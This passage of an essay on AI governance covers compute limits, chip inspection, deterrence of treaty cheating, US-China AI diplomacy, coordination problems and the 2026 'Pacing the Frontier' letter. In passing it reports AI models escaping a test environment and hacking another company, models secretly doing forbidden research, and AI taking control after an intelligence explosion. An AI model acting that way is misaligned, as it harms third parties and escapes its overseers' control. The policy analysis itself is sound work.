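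The research ban is the most intrusive part, but the limits on chips wouldn't last long without it. If training became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, which would mean inspecting home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

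Governments would check compliance with the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and putting auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. This reflects their power, but it would let either country block an inspection of itself. A member could ask to inspect a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but the council would have to agree unanimously. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. With a council of two, that rule would let either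 country insist on inspecting the other.

Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb equipment that a state was using to build superintelligence, even if that state had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack. A small state might well believe this threat, but it is much less believable between two nuclear powers. Each would probably be deterred more by knowing that if it resumed training, the other would too.

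### What could inspectors see?

Large groups of chips are easier to find than small ones. The next table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how quickly a cluster could reach the training limit.

| H100 chips in one place | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easy the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
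| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat of a site that size. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that they aren't disguised data centres. Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they are small enough that inspectors might miss them but could still break the limit in under two weeks.

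Governments could track new chips from the factory, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Even if inspectors knew where chips were, they would still need to check what the chips were doing. With access to a data centre, they could measure its power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the work its operator had declared. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hamper training but still let existing models answer questions. Chips that reliably report their own use could replace many of these visits, but Scher and colleagues favour the estimate that developing them would take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips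 were switched off.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even very soon, though this would require a lot of political will and some help from the countries under inspection.

Two activities would be especially hard to detect. A few researchers with ordinary computers might find a way to build AI with far fewer chips. An existing model might also do the forbidden research itself, which an inspector would have to distinguish from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues considered this second problem minor in August 2025, because the models of the time didn't seem capable enough. It is harder to dismiss now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code.

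### Does cheating pay?

Inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it. The earlier model of two developers can also describe two states. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each. Each state then gets 42.5 if both pause, 52 if it races alone and 5 if both race. If a state that is caught cheating sets off a race, it does better by pausing as long as the chance of being caught is slightly more than one in five.

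A state that ignores the cost of a catastrophe is harder to deter. It gets 47.5 from a joint pause, 72 from racing alone and 35 from a joint race, so inspectors would need a 66% chance of catching it to deter it from cheating. Verification therefore has to be most reliable when the parties are least worried about AI, which is also when they are least likely to pay for it or let inspectors in.

These figures assume that the other side detects cheating before the cheater gains a lasting lead. A state could also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen this to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues concluded that the extra time wasn't clearly worth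 that loss.

### When should the limits end?

States may reject a limit if they can't see how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defined success in a way that would end the treaty. Most only set an expiry date or explained how a member could leave.

Finke looks for conditions under which states could raise a compute limit, and grades them on four criteria. A condition is accurate if meeting it shows that the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. The other two criteria are how much control each state keeps over its own affairs and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

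| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | State control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

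A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could manipulate a condition based on incidents by causing one. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but people would disagree about how to measure it. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the model's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

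Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year limit. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out what AI developers must achieve before the limit could rise. If the states couldn't agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would let them start before settling the hardest question, but a state that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposal. In a prisoner's dilemma, a likely end date also weakens cooperation beforehand, because the threat to stop cooperating later becomes less of a deterrent.

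Finke would also let a state leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up.

The MIRI draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to leave. A state that left would also have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would make leaving much less attractive, but a cautious government might refuse to join an agreement that was so hard to leave.

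### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

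In November, shortly before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, the incident channel still wasn't working. VOA (2026), a broadcaster funded by the American government, cited a Reuters report that the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. The governments planned to use the Shenzhen talks to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models.

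After the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This seems to go further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that the new agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks, so outsiders can't tell what "involved" means or which decisions it covers.

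None of these steps would slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

China has also objected to being left out of American-led groups. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Unless China helped write the rules, it might object in the same way to a treaty that denied chips to non-members.

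Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the agreement they propose in stages. The two countries would start with joint declarations, then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would test ways of monitoring chips before accepting binding limits. As of December 2026, diplomacy is still near the beginning of these stages.

### Is a verified pause realistic?

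Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that an agreement to limit AI wouldn't hold. Each side would have to slow down without being sure the other had, and inspectors can't examine a model the way they examine a nuclear reactor. He also points out that American export controls didn't stop China from making advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

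He prefers restraints that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as keeping people in control of lethal force and setting up channels for communicating in a crisis. Crisis channels fit well, because neither side wants to start a war by mistake. It is less clear that human control does, because if speed wins battles, each side will be tempted to leave people out of decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

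Amir is right that a model is hard to inspect, but under the MIRI plan inspectors would mostly check chips and data centres, which are more like reactors than models are. The export controls are also weak evidence about a treaty. They show that China will work around limits imposed by a rival, but it might behave differently under limits that bound both countries.

The danger that an agreement would favour cheats is more serious. A government that controls its press and courts can probably hide a secret project more easily than one that doesn't. To reduce this advantage, the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and provides for the United States and China to check on each other with their own intelligence services. These measures would help against a project that employed thousands of people, but much less against a small research team.

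Others fear that so much monitoring would give governments too much power over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and that its makers could control it.

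Waiting for clearer evidence of danger would avoid these drawbacks for now, but would make an agreement harder to verify. There are more chips to find every year, and governments may begin to build secret data centres. If simply running a model became dangerous, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Governments can do some of the preparation without a treaty by recording where large numbers of chips are and funding research into monitoring them.

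## Who sets a mechanism up, when adopting it is itself a coordination problem?

Someone has to build a coordination mechanism before anyone can use it. Suppose the pledge for the hundred researchers would take 20 units of effort to set up, including writing the terms and finding someone trusted to count signatures. If all hundred move, each gains 3 (8 instead of 5), so the group gains 300. But a researcher who does the work alone puts in 20 units of effort to gain 3. Each would rather sign a pledge that a colleague has organised, so nobody may ever organise one. Getting a group to adopt the mechanism that would solve its first coordination problem is the second-order coordination problem.

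### Bates's objection and Ostrom's answer

The political scientist Robert Bates gave the classic statement of this problem in 1988. He argued that rules that benefit everybody are themselves a public good, so self-interested people will leave others to supply them. People may also disagree about which rules to have. Showing that an institution would help a group therefore doesn't explain how the group got it. Bates was replying to scholars who argued that people create rules because rules rescue them from prisoner's dilemmas.

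Elinor Ostrom, another political scientist, took up this objection in *Governing the Commons* (1990). One of her cases was the groundwater under Los Angeles, where each landowner gained by pumping more, but together they were draining the supply. In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena was the largest pumper and had the most to lose. When negotiation failed, it sued the others in 1937. State engineers measured the basin for the court and found that people were taking about a third more water than it could sustain. Nearly all the pumpers then agreed to cut back in proportion, and an official monitored them.

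Pumpers in the nearby West Basin saw that this had worked and formed an association to share information, which cost little. They later signed an interim agreement to pump less. It took effect only when the owners of 80% of the water rights had signed, which made it an assurance contract. Ostrom's answer to Bates is that people rarely have to create a whole institution at once. They can start with a cheap step that is useful even if nothing follows, and what they learn makes the next step less risky.

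Her answer has limits. The pumpers had a court that could bind them and a state agency that did the measuring. They were also slow. The Raymond Basin case took seven years to reach a judgment, and the West Basin case took sixteen.

### Trusting the count

After someone builds a mechanism, people still have to believe in it. Yudkowsky points out that a new institution's signal leads nobody to act until people trust it and know that others trust it too. A researcher may be certain that a pledge site counts pledges honestly and still not act, because she doubts that her colleagues are certain.

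Small doubts about the site can greatly reduce the chance that the move succeeds. Suppose 70 researchers have signed, the open journal needs 60, and each signer independently has a 90% chance of trusting the site enough to move. The move then succeeds about 91% of the time, but only about 15% of the time if each signer's chance is 80%. A new site therefore needs the trust of almost all its signers before it has a track record.

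### How the waiting ends

The second problem is often easier than the first, because it may need only one person to act instead of sixty. That person might be an entrepreneur who charges each signer 0.5 if the drive succeeds. Sixty signers would then pay 30, more than the 20 it cost to organise the drive. Kickstarter similarly takes 5% of the money that successful projects raise.

One member of the group, or a few, may also gain enough to pay for everyone, as Pasadena did. A researcher who expected to edit the open journal, and valued that at 25, would organise the pledge herself. A second would-be editor can make the pledge less likely, because each would prefer the other to do the work. If they can't talk, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each volunteers only 20% of the time, and 64% of the time nobody organises the pledge.

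Sometimes an authority already exists and only has to use its power. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, asked scientists to put their papers in a free public archive. In the first months, authors deposited fewer than 5% of eligible papers. Congress made the request a requirement in 2008, and by 2012 authors were complying for about three-quarters of papers. The agency could enforce the rule without a new body because the scientists already depended on it for grants.

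A tool can also spread if it is useful to the first person who adopts it. Callisto, a sexual assault reporting system that opened at two American colleges in 2015, let students write an encrypted, time-stamped account of an assault. A student could ask the system to hold her report until somebody else named the same attacker. This conditional pledge helped only if others used the system, but the record was worth having even if nobody else did.

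Finally, a crisis can make waiting worse than contributing. In November 1907, during a run on New York's trust companies, the financier J. P. Morgan shut their presidents in his library overnight until they agreed to lend $25 million to one of their rivals. If the money hadn't been needed by morning, they might have spent weeks waiting for one another to contribute. Six years later, the United States created the Federal Reserve, partly so that the next rescue wouldn't depend on a private banker.

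### Why pledge sites have stayed small

Pledge sites have existed for about twenty years, and most people have never used one. PledgeBank, which the British charity mySociety launched in 2005, let people promise to do something if a certain number of others did too. Its successes include the Open Rights Group, which began when 1,000 people pledged £5 a month to fund a digital rights campaign group. MySociety has since closed the site.

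In 2007 Andrew Mason started The Point, an American site for the same kind of pledge, but it struggled to make money. He and his colleagues then tried applying thresholds to shopping, offering discounts that applied only if enough people bought. That became Groupon, which went public in 2011. The mechanism hardly changed, but unlike a pledge to attend a protest, each successful deal produced a payment, and the company could take a share of it.

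CollAction, a Dutch non-profit, calls its version of the assurance contract "crowdacting". Thousands of people joined its best-known campaign, a summer without buying new clothes. But one person's decision not to buy a shirt does about as much good whether ten or ten thousand others join. The threshold may make people feel that they are part of something, but it doesn't serve the main purpose of an assurance contract, which is to protect people from wasted effort.

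Where a threshold does matter, people often don't need a website. Members of an editorial board know one another, so they can arrange a joint resignation by email. Strangers do need a site, but they have no reason to visit one with no drives on it, and organisers have no reason to start drives on a site nobody visits. Most groups also need such a pledge only once, so a site has to keep finding new users.

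Refund bonuses add another difficulty because someone has to pay for them. The next table shows what a platform would have left if it paid the bonuses itself and charged 5% of the target when a drive succeeded. The success rates and bonus costs come from the two-minute crowdfunding experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, where each project needed 300.

| Bonus | Drives that succeed | Average fee per drive | Average bonus cost | Left for the platform |
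|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 20%, at any time | 60.5% | 9.1 | 21 | −11.9 |
| 20%, first minute only | 67.0% | 10.1 | 13 | −2.9 |

Both bonuses turn the platform's profit into a loss. The platform could make organisers pay the bonuses instead, but they would have to risk their own money, and many are raising funds because they have none. Backers may also suspect a trick when they are promised money if a project fails. These are reasons for slow adoption, but they don't settle whether bonuses would work if an outside patron paid for them.

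### Who would lose from a better mechanism?

Inadequate equilibria usually benefit somebody, such as the managers who shut down corporate prediction markets that forecast trouble with their projects. Publishers benefit too. They supported a bill, introduced in Congress in December 2011, to stop federal agencies from requiring free access to papers, which would have undone the rule on medical research. Publishers had a lot of money at stake, while each reader stood to lose only a little.

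In January 2012, mathematicians responded by setting up a website where researchers could publicly pledge not to publish with Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, or not to review or edit for it. Thousands signed within weeks. Elsevier withdrew its support for the bill in February, and the bill's sponsors dropped it. But many signers didn't keep their pledge. In 2016, Tom Heyman and colleagues followed up signers in chemistry and psychology and found that more than a third of those who had pledged not to publish with Elsevier had since done so. The boycott helped protect an existing rule but didn't move researchers out of the closed journals.

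Coordination can harm some groups, or the people outside them. A tool that lets a hundred researchers change journals together would also let a hundred landlords raise rents together. Whether an assurance contract takes effect depends only on who signs it, not on whether it harms anyone else. Members of a mob each want to know that others will turn up before they throw a stone, so such a contract might help them too.

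Common knowledge can push a group into a bad equilibrium as well as out of one. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion after investors and founders warned one another in group chats and on social media. Each customer was right to withdraw once the others were withdrawing, and the bank failed the next day. The bank had made real losses, but slower communication might have given it time to raise money.

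A threshold also doesn't test whether a cause is good. Ten thousand people can sign for a mistaken policy as easily as for a sound one, and the rising total may persuade others that the signers have good reasons. A site can screen the drives it hosts, but then users have to trust whoever does the screening. The researchers could limit the harm from a mistake by moving for a year before deciding whether to stay.

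### A letter asking for brakes

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies raised the second-order problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow down together did not exist. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

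The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately reply.

The signers asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a pause, partly because they thought it hard to predict how much automation would speed up AI research, and so didn't know whether they would need a pause. An option can be worth having even if people will probably never use it. If building the tools costs one-twentieth of the loss they would prevent in an emergency, they are worth building for anyone who thinks the emergency is more than 5% likely. The tools also take time to build. In *Frontier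 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi argues that without groundwork people will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

The narrow request also let people with different views on a pause sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Amodei signed although he considers a pause undesirable. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers may have been taking into account an administration that had recently suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks.

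John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably did, since before July a worried researcher at Google might not have known that senior people at Meta and OpenAI were worried too. But the letter established only that many people wanted the tools. No signer promised to use them, and nobody learned at what point any company would agree to slow down.

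The letter also left the work to an existing authority, which had to be willing to do it. Schulman hoped that the companies would start designing mechanisms before the government got involved, whereas OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. By mid-September, President Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House had said that legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

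The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress that members of both parties introduced in July, would create much of what the signers wanted. It would let a new official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if that work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A second bill would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to shut those systems down.

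### What has anyone built since?

Most of the progress has been in measurement and access. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company hardware, office space and internal tools like those its own risk assessors use. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

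An earlier METR review, separate from this scheme, shows the value and limits of such access. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data. Using that data and interviews with staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. The monitor for Ostrom's pumpers answered to a court, whereas METR relies on donations. It takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models.

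The perplexity scores that OpenAI published also come from a tool that is useful to its first user. OpenAI had tracked perplexity for years to guide its own training, so it only had to decide to share the scores. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used them to show that log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70, where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, would take less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. Companies that want to agree on a limit before reaching it therefore have far less time than the pumpers did.

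Within about a week of the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had drafted *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives ideas for how to carry out pacing in the United States first. They argue that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

Larsen and Dean (2026) published a more specific plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then move computing power from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a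 runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use it to set up something more durable.

The plan resembles Ostrom's first steps because audited disclosure would be informative even if nobody agreed to a cap. But the auditor would see a company's most sensitive figures, and a company might report capability research as something else.

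None of these proposals has become the obvious one to rally around. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. He expects governments to try it eventually, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. Relying on a crisis to end the waiting is therefore dangerous, because people facing a deadline adopt whatever is ready.

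A company that adopts a safety measure before its rivals do may find it easier to recruit. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. He adds that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages its rivals to race too. Recruitment is also a weak reason to accept a long slowdown, since many researchers want to work on the most advanced models.

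The companies best placed to build these tools also have the most to gain from controlling them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that pacing would do more good than harm. They would still have the government pay for technology that lets rivals verify an agreement, but would avoid any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Verification tools are less likely to do that than a licensing office, because a small developer could use them to check on a large one.
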